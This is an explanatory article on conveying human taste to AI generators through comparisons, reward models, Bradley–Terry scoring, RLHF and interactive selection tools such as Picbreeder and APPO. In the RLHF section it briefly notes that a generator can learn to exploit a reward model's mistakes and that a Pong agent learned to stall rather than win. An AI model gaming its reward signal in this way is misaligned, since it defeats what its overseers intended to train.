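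Russell and colleagues then tested how much these explanations captured. They collected the readers' clues in a guidebook and told o1-pro, a more advanced OpenAI model, to write articles that avoided everything in it. The readers' majority verdict was still right every time. The new articles had more varied names, for example, but they gave people titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." far more often than human writers do. The researchers also gave the guidebook to GPT-4o and asked it to identify the AI articles. At best it identified 78% of them, compared with 99% for the readers' majority, and it identified only one of the 30 that o1-pro had written to avoid the clues.

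This doesn't prove that the readers relied on clues they could not state, since GPT-4o may have applied the guidebook badly and a newer model might do better. But the commercial detector Pangram, which was trained on examples, caught as many AI articles as the readers did, so the articles contained signs that the guidebook did not convey. Spotting AI text is also a different skill from judging its quality, because an article can be obviously artificial and still be good.

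### What professional writers change

Editing shows more precisely where a fault lies, because the editor has to mark the words. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024), 18 trained writers edited 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction by three AI models. The models had instructions to avoid clichés and ornamental language and to focus on "nuance, simplicity, and subtext". The writers still made 8,035 edits, and all but ten fit into seven categories. The most common were awkward wording (28%), poor sentence structure (20%), unnecessary exposition (18%) and clichés (17%).

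The categories cover almost everything partly because they are so broad. A model can learn little more from "awkward wording" than from "restraint", and the ban on clichés had plainly not been enough. When three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, the passages they marked as faulty overlapped only moderately, at 0.57 where 1 would be perfect. All three objected to a description of numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle", but two called it a cliché and the third called it unnecessary exposition.

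Examples of the edits conveyed more than the labels had. Chakrabarty and colleagues showed AI models some of the writers' corrections, then had the models find and rewrite faults in other paragraphs. The writers generally preferred the models' edits to the unedited text, though they liked human edits better.

### Reasons extracted from choices

Another approach looks for patterns in the choices instead of relying on explanations. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) analysed seven collections of pairwise comparisons between AI answers. Their software finds recurring differences between the two answers, and a language model puts each difference into words. A statistical model then estimates how strongly each difference predicts which answer was preferred, after allowing for length.

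Some results are preferences nobody would have thought to put in a rubric. In one collection, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. In another, headings and bold type raised it by 19. These are correlations, so the people choosing may have been reacting to something that tends to go with headings.

Across the collections, the extracted features achieved 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing. That leaves a third of the predictable preference without a description, comparable to the gap Spangher and colleagues found in some fields. Movva and colleagues also had 5,000 explanations that people had written for their own choices. About 60% matched at least one feature the software found in that pair, compared with 33% for features picked at random, so the software often identified something people said they cared about. When an explanation didn't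 match the software's features, either could have been wrong.

Like any pairwise comparison, the method can find only preferences about things that differ between the two answers. If every draft has a serpent of smoke, no choice between drafts can show that the reader is tired of them, and the narrower a model's output becomes, the more faults its drafts will share. Chakrabarty and colleagues add that people who compare outputs for training usually have to pick one even when both are bad. If the ghost-story customer had been given only the storm and the dead aunt's letter, her answer would have counted in favour of a draft she didn't want.

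## How comparisons train a model, and whose taste it learns

One choice between the storm and the dead aunt's letter tells a developer very little, but a developer who collects enough such choices can train a model on them. The usual procedure is a cycle:

1. The generator writes several drafts for each of many prompts.
2. People see the drafts in pairs and choose the better one in each pair.
3. The developer trains a reward model to predict those choices.
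4. The developer trains the generator to write drafts that the reward model scores highly.
5. The generator writes fresh drafts, people compare those, and the cycle repeats.

Developers need the reward model because nobody could read every draft a generator writes in training. They ask people for comparisons instead of ratings out of ten partly because comparisons are quicker. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*, Bethi, Jhade and colleagues (2026) timed five people, who took 10.7 seconds on average to make a comparison and 27.3 seconds to give a rating. A rating can carry more information than a choice between two things, so comparisons probably save less time than this difference suggests.

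### From choices to scores

People supply only choices, but the reward model has to give each draft a number. Developers usually connect the two with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If draft A has the score *r*A and draft B has the score *r*B, the probability that someone chooses A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*A − *r*B))).

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and it approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other.

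Suppose that A beats B in 8 of 10 trials and B beats C in 7 of 10. The score gap that fits each result is the natural logarithm of wins divided by losses:

- *r*A − *r*B = ln(8/2) ≈ 1.39
- *r*B − *r*C = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85

So A's score is about 2.2 above C's, and the formula predicts that A will beat C about 90% of the time, although nobody has compared them.

The predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave them the same. This means comparisons alone can't show whether any of the drafts is good enough to accept.

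A reward model computes its score from the text of a draft, which lets it score drafts that nobody has judged. In training, the developer adjusts the model to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible:

loss = −Σ log P(chosen draft over rejected draft),

where the sum has one term for each comparison. For the ten trials between A and B, a gap of 1.39 gives a loss of about 5.0. A gap of 0, which amounts to predicting a coin toss, gives 6.9. A gap of 3 gives 6.5, because it implies that B had only a 5% chance in each of the two trials it won. The loss therefore penalises overconfidence as well as ignorance.

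### What the formula assumes

The Bradley–Terry formula places every draft on a single scale and treats any judgement that doesn't fit that scale as chance. Taste can violate these assumptions in several ways.

Suppose a reader is torn between a ghost story and a comic sketch, and chooses each half the time. Someone then corrects a spelling mistake in the ghost story. She chooses the corrected version over the uncorrected one 99 times in 100, which makes the correction worth 4.6 points. The formula predicts that she will now also choose the corrected ghost story over the comic sketch 99 times in 100, but she would almost certainly still be torn. How reliably she chooses between two drafts depends on how easy they are to compare, and a single score for each draft cannot represent that.

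She might also choose A over B for its restraint, B over C for its humour, and C over A for its dread. No set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. The best fit gives all three the same score, which predicts that she is equally likely to choose either one in any pair, even though she chooses without hesitation.

According to Manning's *The Nature of Preferences*, a textbook chapter on training models from human feedback, people's choices also depend on the order of the options and what else is available. The chapter still defends the method as a useful approximation, and the formula has worked well enough to train many successful systems. It is least reliable for comparing drafts that are good in different ways, which is when a reader most needs taste.

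### A backflip from 900 comparisons

The method had an early success in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot called Hopper to do a backflip. They wanted to train AI systems on tasks that people can recognise but can't necessarily demonstrate.

The robot began by moving at random. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. The person could also call the clips equal or say they could not be compared, in which case the researchers discarded the pair. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices while the robot practised to raise the scores the model gave it. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of the person's time, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright each time.

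The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand. Their formula multiplied the speed of the robot's backward roll by a factor that depended mainly on its height. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot trained on this formula did a backflip, but it was "a lot less elegant" than the one trained on human comparisons. This is only one trick by one robot, and the researchers were judging the elegance of a backflip they had trained with their own feedback. Still, it is a clear case of people using choices to convey a standard they had failed to convey fully in a formula.

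Christiano and colleagues also tested the method on tasks with a known score, which they hid from the system. With 700 human comparisons, it did almost as well in simulated robotics as ordinary training on the true score. Results on Atari games were mixed. In the driving game Enduro, training on human feedback worked better than training on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. In Q\*bert, the system never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

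To allow for careless answers, Christiano and colleagues changed the formula to assume that people choose at random 10% of the time. Even a clip with a far higher score then has only a 95% predicted chance of being chosen, so a single mistake by a judge distorts the scores less.

Their experiments also show why the cycle needs fresh comparisons. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, a system trained on Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The early clips came from a bad player, so the reward model had learned little about how a good one should behave. Fresh comparisons reduce this problem, though a generator can still learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes if training goes too far.

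Researchers later applied the method to text. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the generator first learned to write summaries by imitating human ones. People then compared its summaries, and the researchers trained a reward model on those comparisons and adjusted the generator to score higher on it. The imitation step matters because a reward model can learn nothing useful from comparisons between incoherent summaries.

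### Comparisons in image, design and writing models

*Learning User Preferences for Image Generation Models* (Mo, Ba and colleagues, 2025) reviews several ways developers use people's preferences to train image models. They can use predicted preferences to choose or weight the pictures a generator trains on. They can also train against a reward model, as Christiano and colleagues did. A method called D3PO omits the reward model and adjusts the generator directly on people's comparisons.

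Fast Company's *The remarkably human task of giving AI 'good enough' taste* describes how companies including Figma, which makes design software, were training AI models by 2026. Figma found that general models often judge design quality unreliably. It asks its own designers for examples of "great" and "good" work and uses these to train models further. It also trains them for speed, variety and a better grasp of its customers' design systems. The method Figma describes is closer to teaching by graded examples than to collecting comparisons, but with either method designers can supply the standard without writing it down.

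At Surge, which supplies human feedback to AI laboratories, poets and other published writers compare two AI-written pieces side by side, rate them and comment on them. The evidence on giving reasons suggests that they should rate the pieces before commenting. Surge's staff decide who counts as an expert, how to word the instructions and whose choices to weight more heavily. In some arrangements, a second group of experts reviews the first, and poor reviewers lose their position. Nick Heiner, who runs part of this work, told Fast Company that the outcome depends on the taste of the people managing the data as well as that of the experts.

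Edwin Chen, Surge's chief executive, thinks models will inevitably have taste very soon. Ben Huffman, whose company Contra finds work for creative professionals, doesn't believe anyone can give a model taste, although his company also sells professionals' feedback to AI developers. Each man's forecast suits his business. Heiner's remark is more informative, because a company that sells expert judgement has little reason to exaggerate how much depends on its own managers.

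### A favourite that nobody has

When A beats B in 8 of 10 trials, a single reader may have wavered, or eight readers may have firmly preferred A while two firmly preferred B. The score gap is 1.39 in both cases. If a developer pools everyone's comparisons without recording who made them, the reward model cannot distinguish a mild preference that everyone shares from a sharp disagreement.

Pooling can also produce a winner that is nobody's favourite. Suppose 30 readers compare four ghost stories. Ten rank the frightening one first, ten the funny one and ten the sad one. All 30 rank the fourth story, which has a little of everything, second, and each group splits evenly on the remaining two. The fourth story then beats each of the others by 20 votes to 10.

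The mixed story beats the frightening one in 20 of 30 comparisons, because only the ten readers who love the frightening one choose it. The mixed story beats the funny and sad stories by the same margin, and the frightening, funny and sad stories draw with one another. The Bradley–Terry formula fits these results exactly, with the mixed story ln(20/10) ≈ 0.69 points above the others. A generator trained to maximize this score will write mixed stories for all 30 readers, even though none of them would choose one if offered all four.

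A town with money for one statue may do best to compromise on everyone's second choice. But a generator can write a different story for each reader, so it has much less need to compromise.

Changing how preferences are pooled does not fully remove the difficulty. Manning points to theorems in social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, which show that no way of combining people's preferences can meet every reasonable standard of fairness. Fitting separate scores for separate groups can help, as it did when Spangher and colleagues gave each forum's moderators their own weights, but a developer has to know which groups exist and who belongs to them.

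### How much taste people share

Pooling does little harm where people mostly agree, and psychologists have found that agreement depends heavily on what people are judging. In *Beauty and the beholder*, Vessel and Rubin (2010) found that people agreed far more in their preferences for photographs of real-world scenes than for abstract images. *Taxonomy of Individual Variations in Aesthetic Responses to Fractal Patterns* explains that Vessel and Rubin think this is because a scene means much the same thing to most people, while an abstract image suggests different things to each of them. Schepman, Rodway and colleagues similarly found that students' ratings of 20 representational artworks were more alike than their ratings of 20 abstract ones.

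*Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) measured how much people agree in their taste for pictures of faces, natural landscapes, buildings and artworks. People rated the pictures, and in another task they pressed keys rapidly to keep their favourites on the screen. By both measures, they agreed most about faces, then landscapes, and very little about buildings or art.

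Low agreement means that one person's choice is a poor guide to another's. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018) overstates this result by saying that one person's favourite artwork was likely to be another's least favourite, which would mean that people tend to have opposite tastes.

Such disagreement reflects stable individual preferences rather than careless answers. Vessel and colleagues found that people who judged the same pictures twice were about as consistent for paintings and buildings as for faces and landscapes. A reward model trained on pooled choices would treat most of these differences in taste as noise.

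*Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* found that private taste, which belongs to one person and recurs when she judges again, made up about 75% of taste in abstract art and 40% of taste in faces. Shared taste made up the rest. So strangers' choices could be quite a good guide to which holiday photograph someone will like, but a poor guide to which abstract print she will like. These studies measure what people like, though, not which picture is better.

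### Hume's judges and Bourdieu's reply

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), held that some people's judgements deserve more weight than others'. He retells a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who taste wine from a cask. One says it is good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other detects a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

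Hume calls the ability to notice such details delicacy. A good judge also needs sound sense, practice in the art, experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. Hume proposes that the standard of taste is the joint verdict of people with all these qualities. He admits that such people are rare and that the question of how to find them is embarrassing. He answers that whether someone has these qualities is a question of fact, which people can argue about with evidence.

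AI developers could apply this by checking how much and how widely a judge has read. They could also plant a fault in some drafts, such as a narrator who knows something he could not have learned, and see who notices. This tests delicacy, as the key in the cask did, but it doesn't show whether a judge who notices a fault weighs it correctly.

Hume also recommends going through a work more than once, because ornate, superficial beauty pleases at first but soon grows tiresome. The simile of a shadow like a serpent made of smoke is a good example. This is a reason to have people judge a story again after they have read twenty more by the same model.

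Even perfect judges would disagree about some things. Hume thought that a man might love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and that none of these preferences would be mistaken. He also thought that people's tastes could blamelessly differ because of their temperament or the customs of their time and country. So on his account, a single reward model trained only on the best critics would still misrepresent some readers whose taste is not mistaken.

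The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu attacked the idea of qualified taste in *Distinction* (1979). Drawing on surveys of French people in the 1960s, he showed that preferences in music, painting and photography followed education and class background. Manual workers tended to choose *The Blue Danube*, for instance, while highly educated people were more likely to choose Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*. Bourdieu argued that refined taste sets people apart from the classes below them, and that those who have it mistake what they absorbed at home and school for a natural gift. On this view, Hume's judges are simply people with the leisure to practise and compare. Hume's example of someone who would admire the coarsest painting, "a peasant or Indian", gives Bourdieu's argument some support.

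*Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* reports that environment alone, including the environment family members share, appears to determine how typical a person's taste in abstract images is. This fits Bourdieu's emphasis on upbringing, although the finding concerns typicality, not class. In *Warm, lively, rough?*, people who knew more about art agreed with one another no more than other people did about effects such as how lively or rough an artwork seemed. This counts only somewhat against Hume's hope that qualified people will converge, because agreeing on how to describe a painting is different from agreeing on how good it is.

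Bourdieu's evidence is consistent with educated judges noticing real qualities. The key would have been in the cask even if only the sons of rich men had learned to taste iron. But his argument, like the comparison of taste to a code of ritual purity, undermines the assumption that judges who agree must be right. A developer that hires all its judges from a few writing programmes can't treat their agreement as proof that their judgements are correct.

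### Expert and general readers

The choice of judges can reverse the result. In the imitation experiment described earlier (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*), trained writers preferred the human passages until the researchers fine-tuned a model on each author's books. The researchers also gave the passages to 516 college-educated general readers.

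The table gives odds ratios, where a figure above 1 means readers favoured the AI passage and a figure below 1 means they favoured the human one.

| | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, AI working from the brief | 0.13 | 1.82 |
| Writing quality, AI trained on the author's books | 1.87 | 5.42 |
| Likeness to the author's style, AI working from the brief | 0.16 | 1.06 |
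| Likeness to the author's style, AI trained on the author's books | 8.16 | 16.65 |

Before the fine-tuning, general readers thought the AI passages were better written than the human ones, while the trained writers thought the opposite. Training a generator on the general readers' choices would have largely reinforced its existing style, while using the trained writers' choices would have pushed it towards the style of the human passages.

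Part of the difference is that only the trained writers objected to text that seemed artificial. They were less likely to choose a passage the more strongly a commercial AI detector flagged it, and the number of clichés explained about 16% of that link. After the fine-tuning, the detector flagged 3% of AI passages instead of 97%, and the trained writers' objection largely disappeared.

General readers also hardly agreed with one another. On writing quality before fine-tuning, their agreement was 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.41 among the trained writers. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the diversity of general readers' tastes. Inattention could also explain some of the disagreement, since the study apparently did not test whether readers would make the same choices twice. A reward model trained on these readers would learn the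 slight tendency they shared and very little about any individual reader's taste.

The trained writers, who came from leading American writing programmes, were not neutral judges either. Although they never judged their own passages, they were comparing their peers' work with a machine's. That could explain some of their initial hostility to the AI passages, but it makes their later preference for those passages more convincing.

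The fine-tuning itself used no comparisons. It cost a median of $81 per author, including generating a novel's worth of text, and how much the author had published made little difference to the results. Because each model learned from one writer, the researchers didn't have to average different people's tastes. This approach is available only to someone who can point to a body of work and ask for more like it.

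### Models of one person's taste

Developers can also train a reward model to predict an individual's choices. Mo and colleagues did this with data from people who had chosen between pictures made by an image generator. For each new person, their model takes eight pairs of pictures, each with one the person liked and one they disliked, and predicts which of two new pictures the person will choose. It was right 61.68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. PickScore, a general model trained on the same data without regard to who made each choice, was right 57.72% of the time.

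Ten human experts tried the same task on 200 sampled cases. After studying the pictures a stranger had liked and disliked, they predicted the stranger's next choice correctly 57.60% of the time, compared with 60.45% for the personal model. So eight pairs contain some information about a person's taste, but people are not especially good at finding it.

*PALATE* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for retouching portraits that is right more often but learns less from each person. The model adds three scores: one shared by everyone, one for a group of people with similar taste, and a personal adjustment of only 512 bytes. The data for training and testing it came from 25 volunteers, who ranked three professional retouchings of each of 1,000 portraits.

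| Basis of the prediction | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| PickScore, a general model of image preferences | 58.06% |
| PALATE's shared score alone | 71.83% |
| Shared score and group score | 72.83% |
| Shared score, group score and 50 rankings by the new person | 72.94% |

Nearly all of the improvement over PickScore comes from the shared score, which learned from people's judgements of this kind of photograph. Knowing someone's group adds one percentage point. Each ranking of three pictures amounts to three comparisons, so in the last line, 150 comparisons from a new person added 0.11 points. When Wang and colleagues fitted the personal adjustment without special restraints, 50 rankings made the predictions slightly worse, because the model learned chance patterns in those rankings as if they were taste.

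*PALATE* is a weak test of personal taste, however. The volunteers ranked the portraits under five set aesthetic styles, which may have left little room for their own tastes. The final test included only six people, and all the candidates were competent retouchings of the same face. A personal model might gain much more on abstract prints or ghost stories, where people's tastes differ more.

Bethi and colleagues tried to predict five people's ratings of paintings, training each personal model on 140 of that person's ratings. Their models predicted an individual's ratings much less accurately than the average of all five people's ratings. The researchers attribute this to noisy ratings and too little data from each person. Averaging cancels out much of the noise, which makes the average easier to predict than any one person's ratings. A developer who compares models only by accuracy may therefore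 mistake pooled taste for the better target.

No personal model can predict perfectly, because people don't always make the same choice twice, and neither Mo and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report how consistent their participants were. Without that figure, we can't tell whether 61.68% is far below what is possible or fairly close to it.

The ghost-story customer could judge eight pairs of drafts in an evening, and perhaps supply fifty rankings in a few weeks. On this evidence, that might be enough for a model to identify which familiar kind of reader she resembles, but probably not to learn much about how she differs from others of that kind. If she only wants one good paragraph, she can use each choice to steer the next batch of drafts without training the model.

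## How one person steers an AI by choosing among its outputs

The ghost-story customer could keep asking for drafts until she likes one, but her rejections would not affect the later drafts.

A selection loop uses preferences that a person cannot put into words. Each time she chooses among the outputs, the system adjusts the generator's inputs, but not the generator itself, to bring the next batch closer to what she chose. These inputs can be the wording of the prompt, the random numbers the generator starts from, or numerical controls like brightness.

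### How far twenty choices can go

A choice between two drafts carries at most one bit of information, as does a yes or no to a single draft. One bit is enough to halve the possibilities, so a person can pick out her favourite from 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 candidates in 20 choices, provided she never makes a mistake and the system can always find a comparison that splits the remaining candidates evenly. At the pace of Bethi and colleagues' participants, 20 choices take less than four minutes.

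But people do make mistakes. Suppose each choice matches her real preference with probability *p*, and that her mistakes are independent of one another. Each choice then carries at most

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*) bits.

If a person choosing between two outputs is right 75% of the time, each choice provides at most 1 − 0.311 − 0.5 ≈ 0.19 bits of information. Finding one candidate in a million requires about 20 bits, so it takes at least 20 / 0.1887 ≈ 106 choices.

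| How often a choice is right | Bits per choice | Fewest choices to find one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 20 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 38 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 106 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 689 |

Real systems need more than this, because they can't always find an even split. It is also optimistic to assume that her mistakes are independent, because if she misjudges the same pair the same way every time, showing it to her again won't help.

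But few people need the single best candidate. If a thousand of the million candidates would satisfy her, she needs only about 10 choices if she makes no errors, or 53 if she is right 75% of the time.

### Breeding pictures

The oldest kind of selection loop, which researchers call interactive evolution, borrows from animal breeding. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, trace it to Biomorphs, a program that Richard Dawkins described in *The Blind Watchmaker* to illustrate evolution. The program drew simple figures from a short list of numbers that served as genes. Dawkins picked one figure, the program drew a set of slightly altered copies, and he picked again. In the 1990s the artist Karl Sims built museum exhibits in which visitors chose pictures or virtual creatures on a row of screens, and the chosen ones became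 the parents of the next generation.

Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011), in *Picbreeder*, describe a website that opened the method to anyone. Each picture on Picbreeder comes from a small network of mathematical functions, which takes the position of a point and returns its colour. A session goes like this:

1. The site shows 15 pictures.
2. The user selects as many as she likes, from one to 14.
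3. The program mates the selected pictures by combining parts of their networks. It also mutates them, which means altering some of the numbers or adding new functions.
4. The site shows the 15 offspring, and the user selects again.

The first pictures are plain patterns, because their networks are tiny. The networks grow over the generations, so the pictures can become more intricate. A user who likes nothing on the screen can ask for a different set of offspring, and a slider controls how large the mutations are.

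People quickly tire of choosing among outputs. According to a survey cited by Secretan and colleagues, the usual limit is 10 to 20 generations. Half of the pictures published on Picbreeder took 11 generations or fewer in the final session. The site got around the limit by letting anyone continue from a picture somebody else had published, so the average published picture had 151 generations behind it, spread over about ten earlier sessions. One user needed 40 generations to breed a landscape from scratch, while breeding another from an existing landscape took 14.

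Across the site, the number of generations behind a picture had almost no correlation with its rating (0.088). Secretan and colleagues found that only 2% of the 763 top-rated pictures had evolved within 20 generations, but this is limited evidence that long lineages produce better pictures, because 88% of all the published pictures had branched from an earlier one, so most of the low-rated pictures had long histories too. Continuing other people's work let users reach more complicated pictures, but they did not reliably like those pictures more.

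Combining everyone's votes on a single picture worked much less well. An earlier project, Living Image, needed 300 votes for each new generation and completed 25 generations in 14 months.

Woolley and Stanley used Picbreeder to test what happens when selection has a fixed target. They took six pictures that users had bred and ran the same software again, but replaced the users with an automatic rule that favoured whatever most resembled the target picture. The software never reproduced the more complex pictures, although it had produced them when users were choosing. It reproduced the simpler ones, but with much larger networks than the originals had.

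The history of one picture, a skull, suggests why. It took 74 generations to produce, and its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. People kept those images because they liked them, but a rule that selected for resemblance to a skull would have discarded them.

Woolley and Stanley conclude that aiming at a target can stop a search from reaching it, and they report that Picbreeder users who set out to breed a butterfly or a flower also had little success. But their experiment used a formula to measure resemblance, and a person might notice the beginnings of an eye socket in an image that the formula scored as a poor match. Anyone who wants a skull from a modern image generator can also type "skull", so the advice to follow whatever looks promising is most useful for the part of a preference that a person cannot put into words.

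### Choosing the next comparison

Breeding leaves a lot to chance, since the program mutates the chosen pictures without working out which new ones would be most useful to show. Preferential Bayesian optimisation keeps a running estimate of what the person prefers and uses it to pick the most useful comparison to show next.

Suppose a picture has a single control, warmth, with eight settings. The person's ideal is equally likely to be any of them, and she prefers whichever picture is nearer to it. If she compares settings 1 and 2, she will choose 1 only if it is exactly her ideal. She would therefore choose 2 seven times in eight, and her answer would yield only 0.54 bits of information on average. Comparing 4 with 5 splits the possibilities evenly and yields a full bit.

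Now suppose she chooses 5, and her choices are right 75% of the time. The probability that her ideal lies between 5 and 8 rises from 50% to 75%. Settings 5 to 8 now have a probability of 18.75% each, and settings 1 to 4 have 6.25% each. The most even split falls between 5 and 6, with 43.75% at 5 or below and 56.25% at 6 or above, so the system should show her those two. If she never made mistakes, the most even split would be between 6 and 7. The lower settings keep some probability, so later answers can still correct her first choice if it was a mistake.

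Real tools have many controls with continuous values, so they usually replace the table of probabilities with a statistical model called a Gaussian process. It treats the person's preference as an unknown function *f* of the settings and assumes that similar settings have similar values of *f*. It gives an estimate of *f* and a margin of error for every possible picture. The system can use these to calculate the probability that *f*(*x*) > *f*(*y*) for any two pictures, including pictures nobody has seen. Bradley–Terry scores also predict choices, but they come without the margin of error, which the system uses to find where another comparison would be useful. The system then shows a picture whose estimate is either high or very uncertain, since either kind might beat the best one so far.

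Eric Brochu and colleagues applied this approach in 2010 to procedural animation, in which formulas generate the movement and an animator has to find good values for their parameters. Yuki Koyama and colleagues later got more information from each answer by replacing the pair of pictures with a slider. One end of the slider is the best combination of settings found so far, and the other is the combination with the best prospects of improving on it, according to the model. Dragging the slider changes all the settings together, and the person stops where the picture looks best. The system then creates a new slider along a line through that point, and the person repeats the process. If the person can tell 16 positions apart, one drag provides up to four bits of information, compared with one bit for a choice between the ends.

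Li, Liao and Holz (2026), in *Preference-Guided Prompt Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation*, point out that these models struggle when there are very many controls. The models also need controls to exist. A photograph has brightness and contrast, but there is no obvious control for moving from a dead aunt's letter to a warm kettle.

### What the generator puts within reach

The number of choices a person needs to make depends on how many possibilities there are. Secretan and colleagues quote a calculation by Jon McCormack for images of 500 by 400 pixels with 24 bits of colour per pixel. There are about 10 to the power of 1,444,944 such images, nearly all of them meaningless speckle. Singling one out would take 4.8 million error-free choices, or more than a year and a half of comparing pictures without a break.

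Picbreeder's networks narrow the range of images considerably, because their functions tend to produce symmetry and repetition, but random networks still produce patterns that do not look like anything in particular. A modern image generator is trained on real pictures, so almost everything it makes is a picture of something, and a person can use her few bits to choose between good candidates. Hall and Yaman (2024) combined the two approaches in *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space*. They trained a generator to turn lists of numbers into art images, then evolved the lists, partly using people's evaluations.

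The narrowing makes anything the generator rarely produces harder to reach. Reaching an output that the generator produces with probability *p* takes log₂(1/*p*) bits of selection. In the earlier example, training on raters' choices cut the share of stories that open with a warm kettle from 20% to about 2%, so getting such an opening takes about 5.5 bits instead of 2.3. If a generator never wrote about kettles, no number of choices between its drafts would lead to a story about one.

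A fixed set of candidates has the same effect. *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback* (2024) describes a system that picks two prompts from such a set, makes a picture from each, and asks which picture the user prefers. In tests with simulated preferences, it found good prompts with few comparisons. But if the set holds 1,000 prompts, ten error-free choices can find the best one, and further choices cannot improve the result, even if that prompt is mediocre. Li and colleagues make this objection, and their own system avoids the problem by writing new prompts as it goes.

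### Rewriting the prompt from chosen pictures

Li and colleagues' system is called adaptive preferential prompt optimization (APPO). The user writes a short prompt that names everything the picture must contain, such as a signpost at a crossroads near water. A language model writes nine versions of the prompt in very different styles, and an image generator turns each into a picture. The user marks the pictures she likes and never has to explain why or see the prompts behind them.

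Suppose she marks two. The next nine prompts come from three sources:

- **The two she chose.** They go through unchanged, so the new batch still contains prompts she has approved.
- **Three corrected prompts.** The language model compares the chosen prompts with the rejected ones and describes how they differ (for example, faded colours and evening light instead of neon). It then rewrites rejected prompts to match that description.
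- **Four new variations.** The model crosses the chosen prompts with each other and mutates the results, much as Picbreeder does with its networks.

If the corrected prompts are too similar to the chosen ones, the system is meant to mutate the others more strongly, so that the user does not see nine versions of one picture. (The formula printed in the paper does the reverse, presumably by mistake.) A last check restores anything lost from the original prompt.

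Both the corrections and the variations help. In tests with simulated users, the full system brought pictures 19.6% closer to a hidden target than simple paraphrasing did. The gain fell to 9.4% without the variations and to 9.9% without the corrections.

Sixteen people aged 24 to 28 then tried APPO and three alternatives. One task was to match a given picture, and the other was to produce an idea of their own. With APPO they were satisfied after fewer than four rounds on average, compared with more than six for PromptCharm, a tool that helps people edit prompts. The other two systems, one that took written feedback and one that asked clarifying questions in words, needed about as many rounds as APPO but significantly more time. People also found APPO less tiring. They rated it lower for letting them express themselves, which is unsurprising because they could only click.

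The comparison favours APPO in some ways. Unlike PromptCharm, APPO showed nine pictures per round, so a user who finished in four rounds had seen up to 36. The time figures leave out the wait for images, which was about 20 seconds for a batch of nine and under five for a single one. The written-feedback and question systems also showed nine pictures, but made them from paraphrases of one prompt, so their users saw less variety. Some of APPO's advantage may therefore come from its more varied pictures rather than from what it learned from people's choices.

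Participants failed to get a satisfactory picture in only two of APPO's 32 trials. One man wanted Jörmungandr, the serpent of Norse myth, but couldn't remember its name, so he asked for a big creature with a long coiled body, sharp teeth and scary eyes. The system generated many fantastic beasts but never the right one. The other participant wanted many features at once and marked any picture that had one of them, hoping the system would combine them. Those pictures also had features the participant did not want, and APPO couldn't determine which features the participant had chosen them for.

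### Asking with pictures

*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that avoids that ambiguity by varying one thing at a time. Someone asks for an app icon for a hiking club. The system asks what the main element should be, and shows a mountain, a backpack, a pair of boots and a trail, each in its own picture. It keeps everything else as constant as it can, so the reason for her click on the mountain is clear. The system adds "mountain" to a list of requirements, which she can read and edit, and asks another question. When she is ready, it turns the list into a prompt.

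To decide what to ask, the system has a language model imagine many complete versions of what the user might want. It then scores each possible question as

importance of the feature × uncertainty about the answer,

with uncertainty measured in bits. A question with four equally likely answers scores 2 bits. One with two answers, where the first is 90% likely, scores only 0.47. But if the second question concerns a feature that matters five times as much, its score rises to 2.3 and the system asks it first.

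Wen and colleagues asked 128 people to design something, such as a logo or a bedroom, in up to 15 minutes. Half used the system and half wrote and revised prompts by hand. Those who used the system rated how well the result matched their intentions at 21.8 out of 28, compared with 18.2 for those who wrote prompts. They also needed fewer images to reach a result they were satisfied with, an average of 4.9 compared with 8.1. The workload reported by the two groups did not differ significantly. One participant began with 21 words about a large bedroom with a fireplace and ended, six images later, with a 160-word prompt that specified pastel murals and a limestone hearth.

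The reduction in images is smaller than it sounds, because every question came with its own pictures. The 64 people who used the system answered 676 questions, or nearly 11 each. At four pictures per question, each person saw more than 40 pictures in addition to the 4.9. Participants found only about half of the questions useful, and some wanted to be able to skip or undo one. The higher ratings are more persuasive, but they measure how well people felt the system had understood them, and nobody else judged the images.

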